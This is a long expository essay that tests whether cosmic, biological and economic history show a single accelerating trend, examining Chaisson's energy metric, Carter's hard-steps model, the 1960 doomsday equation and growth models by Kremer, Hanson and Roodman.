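*Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver* (2011), by the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, is the main attempt to measure a rise across cosmic history without counting milestones. Chaisson measures the energy that flows through a system each second, divided by the system's mass. He divides by mass because far more energy flows through stars and galaxies than through any living thing, although he considers life more complex.

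The unit is the erg per second per gram, which equals a ten-thousandth of a watt per kilogram. The Sun gives out about 4 × 10^33 ergs a second and has a mass of about 2 × 10^33 grams, so its value is about 2. For human society, Chaisson divides the 18 trillion watts people used at the time by the total body mass of nearly seven billion people.

| System | Origin, years ago | Ergs per second per gram | Average doubling time since the row above |
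|---|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | 12 billion | 0.5 | – |
| Sun | 5 billion | 2 | 3.5 billion years |
| Earth's geosphere | 4 billion | 75 | 190 million years |
| Plants | 3 billion | 900 | 280 million years |
| Animals | 500 million | 40,000 | 460 million years |
| Human society | 0 | 500,000 | 140 million years |

*Values and dates from Chaisson; doubling times calculated from them.*

The values rise a millionfold, but the rise doesn't accelerate smoothly. Its doubling time lengthens twice between the geosphere and the animals. The clearest acceleration is in Chaisson's figures for people. He gives about 40,000 for early humans with fire (perhaps 165,000 years ago), 100,000 for farmers 10,000 years ago, and 500,000 today. The doubling time falls from more than 100,000 years in the first interval to about 4,300 years in the second.

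The series also begins too late to test the slowdown. Its oldest entry is a galaxy, so it leaves out nucleosynthesis, recombination and the first stars. And it shows the level the measure had reached when each kind of system appeared, rather than how often major changes took place.

#### Objections to the ranking

*Reexamining “Free Energy Rate Density” as a Complexity Metric* calls some of Chaisson's results counterintuitive, such as his finding that much less energy flows through a gram of an active star than through a gram of human brain. Those results could still be right, but several of his other figures make the ranking hard to defend.

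Massive stars are the biggest problem for the claim that values rose over cosmic time. Chaisson calculates that the value for a star with ten times the Sun's mass rises from about 600 to 4,000 as it fuses hydrogen and then heavier elements. Astronomers think many of the first stars were at least that massive, so more than 13 billion years ago the universe probably already contained systems with higher values than the average plant. The smooth rise in the table depends on choosing the Sun to represent stars. Chaisson limits his examples to systems that fostered life on Earth, but there is a good case for including massive stars because they made much of the oxygen in our bodies.

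Energy flow also ranks some systems in an order few people would accept. Maize and sugar cane score about 22,500, slightly more than the 22,000 that Chaisson gives for *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, counting only the energy in its food. Near the end of its life the Sun will reach about 2,000, more than twice the average for plants. Chaisson replies that an ageing star does become more complex as it forms layers of different elements. Astronauts on the International Space Station score about ten million, 20 times as much as human society, even though they depend on that society for everything they use.

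The results can change enormously depending on what counts as part of the system. Chaisson counts only people in the mass of human society because he is interested in the energy flowing through the human group. Researchers in Israel estimated in 2020 that buildings, roads, machines and other human-made objects weighed about 1.1 trillion tonnes. Including that mass would reduce society's value to about 160, less than a fifth of the value for plants. Similarly, Chaisson gives the Earth's geosphere a value of 75, but dividing the sunlight the planet absorbs by its whole mass gives only about 0.0002.

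Greater efficiency can also lower energy rate density without making a system simpler. A computer chip that does the same calculations with half the energy has half the energy rate density, but its design may be more complex. Chaisson calls his proposal a working hypothesis and does not claim that energy is the only useful measure of complexity. The figures support the narrower claim that living things and human societies use far more energy for their mass than the Sun or the Milky Way does.

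### The rate of star formation

Star formation is a better test of pace because astronomers can measure its rate without compiling a list of important events. Light from more distant galaxies left them longer ago, so observing galaxies at different distances shows the universe at different ages. Young, massive stars give off a lot of ultraviolet light, and the dust around them absorbs some of it and glows in the infrared. Astronomers can add up both kinds of light to estimate the mass of new stars formed each year in a given volume, after adjusting for the expansion of the universe.

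In a 2014 review, Piero Madau and Mark Dickinson found that the rate of star formation rose for about 3.5 billion years after the Big Bang and peaked about ten billion years ago. It had fallen to about a third of that peak by the time the Sun formed, and is now roughly a ninth of it.

Star formation is only one process, so its history can't represent all cosmic change. Star formation sped up during the early period when Korotayev's curve slows down, which is another reason not to treat that curve as a general law of the cosmos. But star formation had been slowing for billions of years before life appeared on Earth, and it kept slowing while life and human societies developed.

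## Did biological evolution speed up?

Kurzweil claims that each stage of evolution speeds up the next, starting with biology. Kurzweil (2007) argues that DNA preserved designs that worked, which made it easier for new bodies to evolve, and that those bodies made larger brains possible. He says DNA took billions of years to evolve, but the animal body plans of the Cambrian explosion took only 10 or 20 million.

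In 1995 the evolutionary biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry gave a more careful account of such stages, listing eight "major transitions" in how living things store and pass on information. In most of them, things that used to reproduce separately became parts of a larger whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, simple cells merged into complex ones, and cells joined into animals and plants. The eighth was human language.

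The list supports Kurzweil's idea that evolution can acquire new methods, but it doesn't imply that evolution sped up. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry themselves saw no theoretical reason to expect lineages to become more complex over time. Biologists have since narrowed the definition of a major transition to the emergence of new kinds of individual, according to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024). The narrower definition excludes language and adds changes unrelated to human ancestry, such as the evolution of the colonial Portuguese man o' war.

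Kurzweil's last biological stage covers the few hundred thousand years in which *Homo sapiens* evolved. It concerns a single species, and new species can form quickly in any period. About 500 species of cichlid fish evolved in Lake Victoria within roughly the last 16,000 years, so the shortness of the human stage is not evidence that evolution sped up.

### An early start and a long wait

The last universal common ancestor, or LUCA, is the most recent organism from which all living things descend. Biologists estimate its age with molecular clocks, which convert differences between genes into time. *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution* (Westall, 2025) gives a range of 4.33 to 4.09 billion years ago, within about 450 million years of the Earth's formation. Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues based their estimate in *The nature of the last universal common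 ancestor and its impact* (2024) on genes that had duplicated before LUCA lived. They inferred that LUCA already had about 2,600 proteins, a number comparable to that of modern bacteria. The oldest rocks with possible chemical traces of life are younger, dating from about 3.7 billion years ago.

If the molecular clocks are right, DNA took a few hundred million years to evolve on Earth, not billions. Kurzweil may have been including the time before the Earth existed, because in a talk for Edge he began this stage with a "chaotic swirl of mass and energy". His next stage, the Cambrian explosion, is a bigger problem. It began some 3.6 billion years after LUCA, but Kurzweil counts only the time it lasted. Including the time between LUCA and the explosion makes the second stage about eight times as long as the first, even with the youngest date for LUCA.

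| Step | Years ago | Wait until the next step |
|---|---|---|
| LUCA | 4.33–4.09 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | 3.2–2.8 billion | 1.35 billion |
| Complex cells | At least 1.67–1.63 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Animals | At least 570 million | 570 million |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | – |

*Waits calculated from the middle of each range.*

The first three waits are about the same length, and only the last is much shorter. All four points would still lie within about a factor of two of Kurzweil's line on his log-log chart, so a three-billion-year stretch without any clear acceleration can go unnoticed there.

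Geologists call the period from about 1.8 billion to 800 million years ago the "boring billion", because the climate and the chemistry of the oceans seem to have changed little. The name doesn't describe the biology well. The oldest known fossils of eukaryotes, complex cells that keep their DNA in a nucleus, come from this period. In 2024, palaeontologists described simple multicellular filaments from northern China that are about 1.63 billion years old. Algae with chloroplasts, the parts of the cell that carry out photosynthesis, had appeared by about 1.03 billion years ago. Sexual reproduction is probably at least as old, since the common ancestor of all living eukaryotes had it. Large organisms, however, remained rare throughout the period.

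The pace of evolution clearly rose towards the end of the Precambrian, the roughly four billion years before the Cambrian. Large, soft-bodied organisms appear in rocks about 574 million years old. The Cambrian began 539 million years ago, and most major groups of animals with a good fossil record appeared within its first 25 million years or so, during the Cambrian explosion. Evolution then slowed in arthropods, the group that includes insects and crabs. In 2013, Michael Lee and colleagues estimated that arthropod anatomy evolved about four times as fast during the explosion as it did later, and arthropod genes about five and a half times as fast.

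Mass extinctions interrupted the later record. The worst came 252 million years ago, at the end of the Permian period, and probably killed more than 80 per cent of marine species. In 2000, James Kirchner and Anne Weil found that new genera (groups of closely related species) appeared fastest about 10 million years after a peak in extinctions. The delay was similar for large and small extinctions throughout the fossil record. If evolution had generally accelerated, the delay should have shortened over time. Later work that corrected for gaps in the record reduced the estimated delay.

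Extinctions also determined when some of Kurzweil's milestones happened. Mammals had existed for well over 100 million years when an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, but most large mammals evolved only after the dinosaurs died out. The timing of the impact did not depend on any feedback within evolution.

### Which changes had to wait for oxygen?

The early atmosphere had almost no free oxygen. During the Great Oxidation Event, which was under way by 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, oxygen rose permanently above 0.001 per cent of its present level. Estimates of oxygen over the following billion years or more range from 0.05 to 10 per cent of the present level. Oxygen settled near today's level only 420 to 400 million years ago. Mills and colleagues compared this history with the oxygen levels that later forms of life needed.

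| | Minimum oxygen, as a share of today's | When the atmosphere had enough |
|---|---|---|
| Complex cells | 0.001–0.4% | By about 2.2 billion years ago |
| Animals | Around 0.1–1% | Disputed |
| Permanent human settlement | 53–59% | Reliably by about 400 million years ago |
| Open fires | 88% | Around the same time |

The highest places where people live permanently show how little oxygen humans can live with. On this evidence, the atmosphere was unsuitable for humans for the first 91 per cent of the Earth's history.

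An experiment with yeast suggests another way oxygen could have delayed the evolution of animals. Researchers grew clusters of yeast cells with no oxygen and with 27 and 72 per cent of today's level. The clusters grew significantly larger without oxygen and at 72 per cent, but stayed closer to their original size at 27 per cent. A little oxygen may therefore have been worse for multicellular life than none. Mills and colleagues are cautious about applying this to animals, because animals' single-celled ancestors probably had whip-like tails that could drive water through a colony and bring in more oxygen.

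Oxygen levels can explain why a change did not happen earlier, but they can't fully explain its timing. The atmosphere had enough oxygen for complex cells about 550 million years before their first known fossils, and enough for humans about 400 million years before they appeared.

The history of oxygen gives Kurzweil's feedback some support, since microbes produced the gas that animals later needed. But an atmosphere like today's developed about 2.6 billion years after the first oxygen-producing microbes appeared, so this feedback was too slow to produce a smooth acceleration. Geologists still debate how much of the delay came from volcanic activity and changes in the Earth's crust.

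### Did marine diversity grow hyperbolically?

Counts of animal groups offer a test that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of milestones. At a 2005 conference near Moscow, the palaeontologist Alexander Markov and Korotayev noticed a similarity between the graphs they presented, one of marine diversity and the other of China's population. In 2007 they reported that the number of marine animal genera had followed a hyperbolic trend over the past 542 million years.

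When the number of genera doubles, the rate at which new ones are added quadruples on a hyperbolic curve but only doubles on an exponential one. Korotayev, Markov and Grinin give the fits for marine genera and three other counts in *Modeling of Biological and Social Phases of Big History*.

| Count | R², exponential | R², hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| Marine genera | 0.463 | 0.854 |
| Marine species | 0.51 | 0.91 |
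| Land genera | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Marine and land genera | 0.67 | 0.95 |

The hyperbola fits marine life better than the exponential curve because the recorded number of genera stayed fairly level for much of the Palaeozoic era, which ended 252 million years ago, and later climbed steeply. An exponential curve with one doubling time can't match both parts. Each formula has two adjustable constants, so the hyperbola's better fit doesn't come from extra flexibility.

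Korotayev and colleagues propose that a feedback explains the trend. In their account, more genera make communities more complex and stable, which helps genera survive longer and so increases diversity further. New species can also create opportunities for others. The evidence for a single mechanism is mixed. Diversity grew faster in the Mesozoic, the age of the dinosaurs, mainly because fewer genera died out. Growth sped up again in the Cenozoic, the last 66 million years, largely because more new genera appeared. Neither the rate of extinction nor the rate of new appearances shows a clear trend over the whole period.

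#### Younger rocks and the pull of the recent

Part of the rise may come from the fossil record itself. Young rocks are more widely available than old ones and usually less damaged by heat and pressure. Their sediment is often still soft, so collectors can sieve out small shells that would be hard to extract from solid rock.

Another bias comes from knowing which animals are alive today. Palaeontologists often count a genus as present for the whole time between its first and last known appearances. Suppose two genera each last 100 million years and leave a single fossil, halfway through. The first lived from 300 to 200 million years ago, so it appears in the record at just one moment. The second still exists, so palaeontologists count it for the whole 50 million years since its fossil formed. David Raup called this effect the "pull of the recent". It raises the count towards the present and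 makes recent genera seem longer-lived, which is also what the proposed feedback predicts.

The size of the effect varies. In 2003, David Jablonski and colleagues found that 95 per cent of living genera of bivalves, the group that includes clams and mussels, also have fossils from the last few million years. The pull of the recent therefore explained only about 5 per cent of the Cenozoic increase in bivalves. However, bivalves preserve better than many other animals.

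A larger 2008 study by John Alroy and colleagues tried to correct for unequal sampling more generally by comparing similar-sized samples from different periods, using records representing about 3.5 million fossil specimens. Older counting methods reproduced the familiar steep rise, but with the corrections, marine diversity was less than twice as high in the Neogene period, which began 23 million years ago, as it had been around 400 million years ago. Korotayev and colleagues cite contrary work, which found that several biases in counts of local diversity largely cancel out and that the real increase was probably larger than it appears. The evidence supports some growth in diversity, but the hyperbola depends on the size of the late rise, which is still disputed.

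Even the uncorrected trend does not match the curve on Kurzweil's chart or point to a singularity this century. If the number of genera rose tenfold in 540 million years along a hyperbola, it would become infinite 60 million years from now, and its next doubling would take 30 million years. If it only doubled in 400 million years, it would become infinite 400 million years from now.

### Why the path to humans looks directed

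In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould explained how the maximum complexity of life could increase without any drive towards complexity. Life began near the minimum, because a cell much simpler than the first ones could not survive. If later changes add and remove complexity equally often, lineages will still spread towards greater complexity, because they cannot fall below the minimum. Gould compared this to a drunk staggering along a pavement between a wall and a gutter. The drunk's steps are random, but he always ends up in the gutter because the wall blocks the other side.

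Most organisms can stay near the minimum level of complexity. Bacteria are still far more numerous than animals, and some complex lineages have become simpler. Myxozoans, for example, are tiny parasites related to jellyfish that have lost most of their ancestors' tissues, and some have only a few cells at certain life stages.

The human lineage is one of those that moved furthest from the minimum level of complexity. Tracing it from the first cells must therefore show an overall rise in complexity, whether or not evolution favours complexity, and it leaves out the branches that stayed simple or became simpler. Choosing humans as the endpoint builds in a trend towards greater complexity before anyone chooses the milestones.

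Biologists can test Gould's explanation by looking at lineages that start well above the minimum complexity. If changes are unbiased, these lineages should become simpler about as often as they become more complex. Daniel McShea tested this on mammal backbones in 1993 and found no general tendency towards complexity. But in 2015, Noel Heim and colleagues found that the average body volume of marine animal genera had grown about 150-fold since the Cambrian, more than random drift could explain. Larger-bodied groups had produced more new genera. This trend is in body size rather than complexity, but it shows that Gould's argument doesn't explain every long-term increase.

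His argument also explains an increase in complexity better than an acceleration. A lineage that drifts at random typically takes four times as long to move twice as far. A growing number of lineages would raise the maximum complexity faster, but even if their number grew exponentially, the maximum would tend to rise at a steady pace. A claim of acceleration therefore still needs evidence of real bursts, such as the Cambrian explosion. But random spreading can explain the increase without a law that led evolution towards people.

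### The hard-steps model

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed a model in which the major steps to intelligent life don't speed up. Some of these steps are "hard", meaning they would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. Carter's *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) compares them to throwing two sixes in a row, which is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen. Most planets never complete the steps, but observers can only find themselves on one that did.

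Suppose *n* hard steps have to happen in a fixed order within a habitable period of length *T*. At any moment, the next step is very unlikely, and its chance stays about the same throughout the period. On the few planets where all *n* steps happen in time, their dates are therefore distributed like *n* dates chosen at random from the period and put in order. The average date of step *r* is

*r* × *T*/(*n* + 1).

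The average gap between steps is *T*/(*n* + 1), which is also the average time left after the last one. The formula does not depend on how hard each step is. For example, one step might normally take 100 billion years and the next 10,000 billion. On planets that complete both within 6 billion years, they happen on average after 2 and 4 billion years, even though the second is a hundred times harder.

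Carter first assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for about another 5 billion years, which suggested only one or two hard steps. Later climate models reduced that estimate to about 1 billion. If five sixths of the habitable period has passed, the formula gives five steps. In 2007 Carter preferred five if life began on Earth and six if it began on Mars. His six steps were the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, complex cells, sex, large animals and human civilisation.

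The known record fits this fairly well. Mills and colleagues compared eight published lists of hard steps and took the five most popular candidates, the same five kinds as in the table above. Using the oldest undisputed physical evidence for each, they found an average gap of 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion. For five steps, the model predicts more irregular spacing, with a standard deviation of about 85 per cent of the average gap. But there are only four gaps, and their lengths depend on which steps are chosen. John Barrow and Frank Tipler's 1986 list also included early eyes, chordates and internal skeletons, which would fall much closer together.

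The model also affects what the early date for LUCA means. Inference's *A Lonely Universe* describes a 2002 argument that the faster life began on Earth, the more probable it is on similar planets. The economist Robin Hanson had disputed this kind of reasoning in *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998), because people could only find themselves on a planet where the first step left enough time for the others. If five hard steps all happen within 5.6 billion years, the first has about a 31 per cent chance of happening in the first 400 million. An early start is therefore only weak evidence that life begins easily.

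One version of the model can produce acceleration without feedback. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) adds catastrophes that undo earlier steps. If these hit complex life harder than simple life, the steps on successful planets tend to come closer together towards the present, because the later steps have to follow quickly, before another catastrophe reverses them.

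### Could the environment explain the timing?

In a paper published in *Science Advances* in February 2025, Mills and colleagues suggest that there may have been no hard steps. On their account, each change became likely once the environment allowed it, and the environment took billions of years to become suitable for humans. They don't claim to have disproved Carter's model.

Their case depends partly on whether the proposed steps happened only once, since uniqueness is the main reason to think them improbable. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out, or the first success may have prevented a second. Chloroplasts, for example, long seemed to have originated only once, when a complex cell absorbed a photosynthesising bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists then found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had independently acquired similar structures only 90 to 140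 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If the same thing had happened to such a small group in the Precambrian, it would probably have left no recognisable trace.

Losses of this kind could also make evolution appear to speed up. In 2006 the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij found that innovations that seemed unique were more often Precambrian than those that had evolved repeatedly. If extinction has erased many early innovations, innovation was more frequent in the distant past than the surviving record suggests.

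In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson accepts that any particular step could have been delayed until the environment was right. He objects that this doesn't explain why the steps are evenly spaced, or why the gaps between them are about as long as the billion or so years of habitability remaining. He considers this match a remarkable coincidence if there were no hard steps. The match is rough, however, because Mills and colleagues estimate the remaining time at 0.5 to 1.5 billion years, and four gaps are too few to establish that the spacing is regular.

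Observations of other planets could help decide between the explanations. If the origin of life is a hard step, astronomers should rarely find signs of life in the atmospheres of Earth-like planets. If photosynthesis is hard but life is not, they should find many inhabited planets without oxygen and few with it. If Mills and colleagues are right, both kinds should be common, and a planet's age may determine which kind it is.

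Hanson expects the regular spacing to end with humans. He thinks if people spread visibly through space, they will probably do so in far less than a million years, which is too soon for another hard step. He bases this on the speed of human development, not on a trend in the earlier history of life.

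## Has human history followed one accelerating curve?

World population and economic output can be used to test for acceleration without relying on milestones. Both grew far faster in the twentieth century than in prehistory. It is less clear whether their growth followed a single curve, and world population stopped following the best-known proposed curve about half a century ago.

### The doomsday formula

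On 4 November 1960, the journal *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. The three authors suggested that people are different because they can communicate and form "coalitions" against nature. A larger population might then grow at a faster rate:

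(1/N) dN/dt = aN^(1/k).

Here N is the number of people, the left-hand side is the growth rate, and a and k are constants. The solution is

N = K/(t* − t)^k,

which becomes infinite at t*. The authors fitted it to 24 published estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. They obtained K = 179 billion, k = 0.990 and t* = 2026.87, with a typical error of about 7 per cent. Since k is almost 1, the curve is nearly a simple hyperbola, and the growth rate is nearly proportional to the number of people.

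The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November, but the 1960 paper gives a margin of 5.5 years on either side. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who called the exact day a joke because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* says the paper doesn't give this as the reason. Von Foerster had worked as a stage magician, according to Tribune Online's *Scientist reacts to 1960 article predicting world will end on November 13* (2026).

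Even the margin of 5.5 years was too narrow, because it depended on the best-fitting curve being correct. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model, shows that a curve with a singularity in about 2100 and k = 1.17 also fits reasonably well. If that curve is set to match the 1960 population of three billion, it overstates the population of 1700 by about 40 per cent. But it gives under 6 billion for 2020, while the 1960 formula gives nearly 27 billion. Two curves that both pass near the old estimates can therefore differ more than fourfold only 60 years later.

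### Population up to the doomsday date

Later writers often round the exponent to 1 and the date to 2027. In Korotayev's version, the population in year t, in millions, is 215,000/(2027 − t). This formula fits the population estimates for 1000 to 1970 with an R² of 0.996.

| Year | 1960 formula | Rounded version | UN estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
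| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 30.7 | 7.9 |

*World population in billions; the first two columns are calculated from the formulas.*

On 13 November 2026 there were about 8.3 billion people, and their number was growing by a little under 1 per cent a year. The growth predicted by the formula had become biologically impossible long before then. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the formula implied the population would be doubling every six months by the end of 2025, which is less than the length of a pregnancy.

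Accounts differ on when the formula failed. The historian Alan MacEachern, in an article reprinted in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), dates the failure to about 1993, while Korotayev dates it to the early 1970s. The dates differ because MacEachern is describing the total population and Korotayev the shape of the curve, and the 1960 formula started too low. It gave 4.0 billion people for 1980, when there were already more than 4.4 billion. Population growth could therefore slow for years while the total stayed above the formula's figure. The systems scientist Umpleby reported in *Science* in 1987 that the total was still higher, in "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that this was still true in 1994, about halfway to the predicted date.

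The break appears sooner in the growth rate. Under the formula, this rate equals 0.99 divided by the years left, so it should have been 2.1 per cent in 1980 and 2.7 per cent in 1990. The actual rate was about 1.8 per cent in both years. Textbooks that cited the formula for its accuracy in the 1980s compared totals, which hid a slowdown already under way.

Cohen says von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is true of the equation but less fair to the paper. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that von Foerster never expected the singularity to happen and was making a case about control. Von Foerster's paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat" to hold population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or just over two children per family. The world birth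 rate has since fallen by slightly more than half, close to what the paper proposed, although its authors expected this to require a deliberate control mechanism and discussed proposals such as taxes on large families.

### More people, more ideas

The 1960 paper assumed that cooperation speeds up growth without explaining how. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990* (1993). His basic model needs three assumptions.

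The first concerns land. With a fixed amount of it, twice as many farmers grow less than twice as much food. Write output as

Y = TP^b,

where P is population, T is the level of technology and b is between 0 and 1. Output per person is then TP^(b−1), which falls as population grows.

Kremer then assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that population rises whenever people have more than they need to live on, and stops rising when output per person is back at subsistence level, m. Setting TP^(b−1) equal to m gives

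P = (T/m)^(1/(1−b)).

Better technology therefore increases the population but not income per person. If b is two thirds, a 1 per cent improvement in technology eventually supports about 3 per cent more people.

The last assumption is that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Everyone can use an invention once it exists, so one plough design serves a million farmers as well as it serves ten. Technology then improves at a rate proportional to population:

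(1/T) dT/dt = gP,

where g is a constant. Population grows 1/(1−b) times as fast as technology, so

dP/dt = [g/(1−b)]P².

This curve is a hyperbola, with an exponent of 2 in the growth equation. Ideas allow more people to live, and those people have more ideas.

Kremer compared growth rates with population over a million years. In his series, about 125,000 people were alive in 1 million BC, and their number grew by roughly 0.0003 per cent a year over the next 700,000 years. In the 1960s there were three billion people, and growth was 2 per cent a year. Population had risen 24,000-fold and its growth rate almost 7,000-fold. If growth rates were exactly proportional to population, both would have risen by the same factor, but a three- or fourfold difference is fairly small over such a range. However, comparing only the two ends of the record provides little evidence of how growth changed in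 between.

#### Regions cut off by the sea

Kremer also found a test that doesn't depend on the timing of world growth. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas isolated several inhabited regions from one another. He assumed that they all started with similar technology. If more people produce more ideas, the largest regions should have advanced furthest by about 1500, when European voyages began to reconnect them. Population density is a rough measure of technology, because better technology feeds more people from the same land.

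| Region | Land area, million km² | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 407 million | 4.9 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |

*Kremer's figures, rounded.*

The ranking broadly matches the theory, and so does the history of technology. The Old World had iron and gunpowder, while the Americas had farming and cities but no iron-working. Most Aboriginal Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians had even stopped making bone tools. On Flinders Island, a much smaller island between Tasmania and the mainland, the population died out.

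Better estimates would change the regions' population densities more than their ranking. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about 60 million people lived in the Americas in 1492, four times Kremer's figure. Even that gives the Americas only a third of the Old World's density. Tasmania is a weaker case because the upper estimate of its population makes it more densely populated than Australia.

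The larger problem is that these regions differed in more than size. Jared Diamond noted in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) that 13 of the 14 species of large mammal domesticated before modern times came from Eurasia. Most of Australia is dry. Large regions also contain more kinds of plants and animals, so land area could have encouraged farming even if extra people had contributed no extra ideas. With only four inhabited regions to compare, nobody can separate these causes. The test makes it more plausible that isolation and small populations hold technology back, but it can't show that growth is proportional to population.

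### Hanson's separate growth periods

Robin Hanson proposed a different pattern in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He analyzed estimates of total world output over two million years and found that three periods of exponential growth, each at a different rate, fit them well.

| Period | Doubling time of world output |
|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years |
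| Industry | 6.3 years |

The last figure, 6.3 years, is the doubling time that the economy would approach in Hanson's model once industry dominated completely. World output now takes more than 20 years to double because, in the model, the present economy is still a mixture of farming and industry. In later writing Hanson used about 15 years, which is closer to the twentieth-century record.

Growth in each period in the 2000 paper is between 140 and 250 times as fast as in the one before. Hanson remarked that another jump of this size would give a doubling time of days. Dividing the latest doubling time, 6.3 years, by the same ratios gives nine to 16 days. He said the data only "weakly" suggest such a jump, which is fair because the extrapolation rests on two earlier jumps.

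Hanson's periods and Kremer's hyperbola are more alike than they seem. World output grew by a factor of a few hundred during each of Hanson's periods, and then its growth rate rose by a similar factor. In a hyperbola with an exponent of 2, the growth rate rises in proportion to output, which matches Hanson's pattern on average, so over the long run his curve roughly follows the hyperbola in steps.

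The two accounts differ on what happens within a period. If growth was hyperbolic, farming societies should have grown faster and faster from the first villages to the eve of industry. In Hanson's account, their growth rate should have stayed about the same until something new replaced farming. This difference also affects forecasts. A hyperbola steepens continuously, so recent growth should give some warning of what comes next, whereas in Hanson's account the growth rate can hold steady for a long time before it changes abruptly.

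### Roodman's random hyperbola

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then at the philanthropic organisation Open Philanthropy, assembled estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and fitted an equation to them. In the equation, growth has a regular part and a random part. The random part allows for events such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions, which a smooth curve leaves out.

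In the regular part of the model, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to a power, which Roodman estimated at about 0.55. Each doubling of output therefore raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent. That power corresponds to an exponent of 1.55 in the growth equation, which is lower than Kremer's but still high enough for output to reach infinity in finite time. The random part repeatedly pushes output off this path, with lasting effects. If a plague shrinks an economy, for example, the economy also grows more slowly afterwards because it is smaller.

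Roodman used the fitted equation to simulate many possible futures, starting from the output of 2019. In practically all of them, output became infinite, and the median date was 2047. He did not believe this would happen, but he took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than forecasts of steady growth imply. When he added natural resources that people can use up, some versions of the model ended in collapse instead.

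The model's main difficulty is that recent growth has been too slow. In an equation of this kind, the time left before infinity is one divided by the product of the power and the current growth rate. An explosion 28 years after 2019 would require growth in 2019 of roughly 1/(0.55 × 28), or 6.5 per cent a year, but world output was growing at about 3 per cent. Starting the regular part of the equation from that actual rate puts the explosion around 2080, even if the slowdown of recent decades ends at once.

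Random shocks could explain one slow decade, but Roodman's equation treats each shock as independent of the last. Growth exceeded the model's predictions several times in a row during the Industrial Revolution and has repeatedly fallen short of them since the 1970s. These runs suggest that the process driving growth changed, which is closer to Hanson's picture than to a single equation with noise.

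### How much does the farming era show?

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, examined the case for a hyperbola in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). His two main objections were that the ancient figures are too poor to reveal the shape of early growth, and that the Industrial Revolution may account for the whole result. If growth was slow for thousands of years and then jumped, a hyperbola will still fit the complete record better than a single exponential, because its growth rate rises over time while an exponential's stays constant.

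Nobody counted the world's people in 5000 BC, so historians multiply the number of people each way of life could support on a given area by the area it covered. Estimates for AD 1 run from about 170 million to 400 million, all above the roughly 95 million that von Foerster's formula gives. In one series that the United Nations has used, the population grew only from 300 million to 310 million over the next thousand years, which leaves hardly any growth to fit a curve to. Estimates of output have the same problems, and they also depend on guesses about ancient incomes.

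The table below tests Garfinkel's second objection on Kremer's population series, most of which comes from the historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. It compares growth in each period with growth on a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2027. The last column gives the date when a simple hyperbola through the period's first and last estimates would reach infinity.

| Period | Estimated growth, % a year | Growth on the 2027 hyperbola, % a year | Singularity that the period implies |
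|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 0.004 | 0.01 | About AD 15,000 |
| 5000–3000 BC | 0.05 | 0.02 | About 1900 BC |
| 3000–1000 BC | 0.06 | 0.03 | About 220 BC |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 0.12 | 0.04 | About AD 420 |
| AD 1–1000 | 0.04 | 0.07 | About 2790 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.09 | 0.13 | About 2330 |
| 1500–1700 | 0.18 | 0.24 | About 2160 |
| 1700–1900 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 2020 |
| 1900–1970 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2025 |
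| 1970–2000 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2045 |
| 2000–2020 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 2092 |

*Calculated from Kremer's series up to 1900 and UN estimates from 1970.*

If growth had followed the hyperbola, its rate would have risen about eightfold from 5000 BC to 1500. The estimated rate rose until AD 1, fell by almost two thirds and then partly recovered, ending less than twice as high as it began. It averaged 0.07 per cent a year over the whole 6,500 years, a doubling time of about 1,000 years, close to Hanson's 909 years. A steady growth rate with large interruptions describes the farming era at least as well as steady acceleration does.

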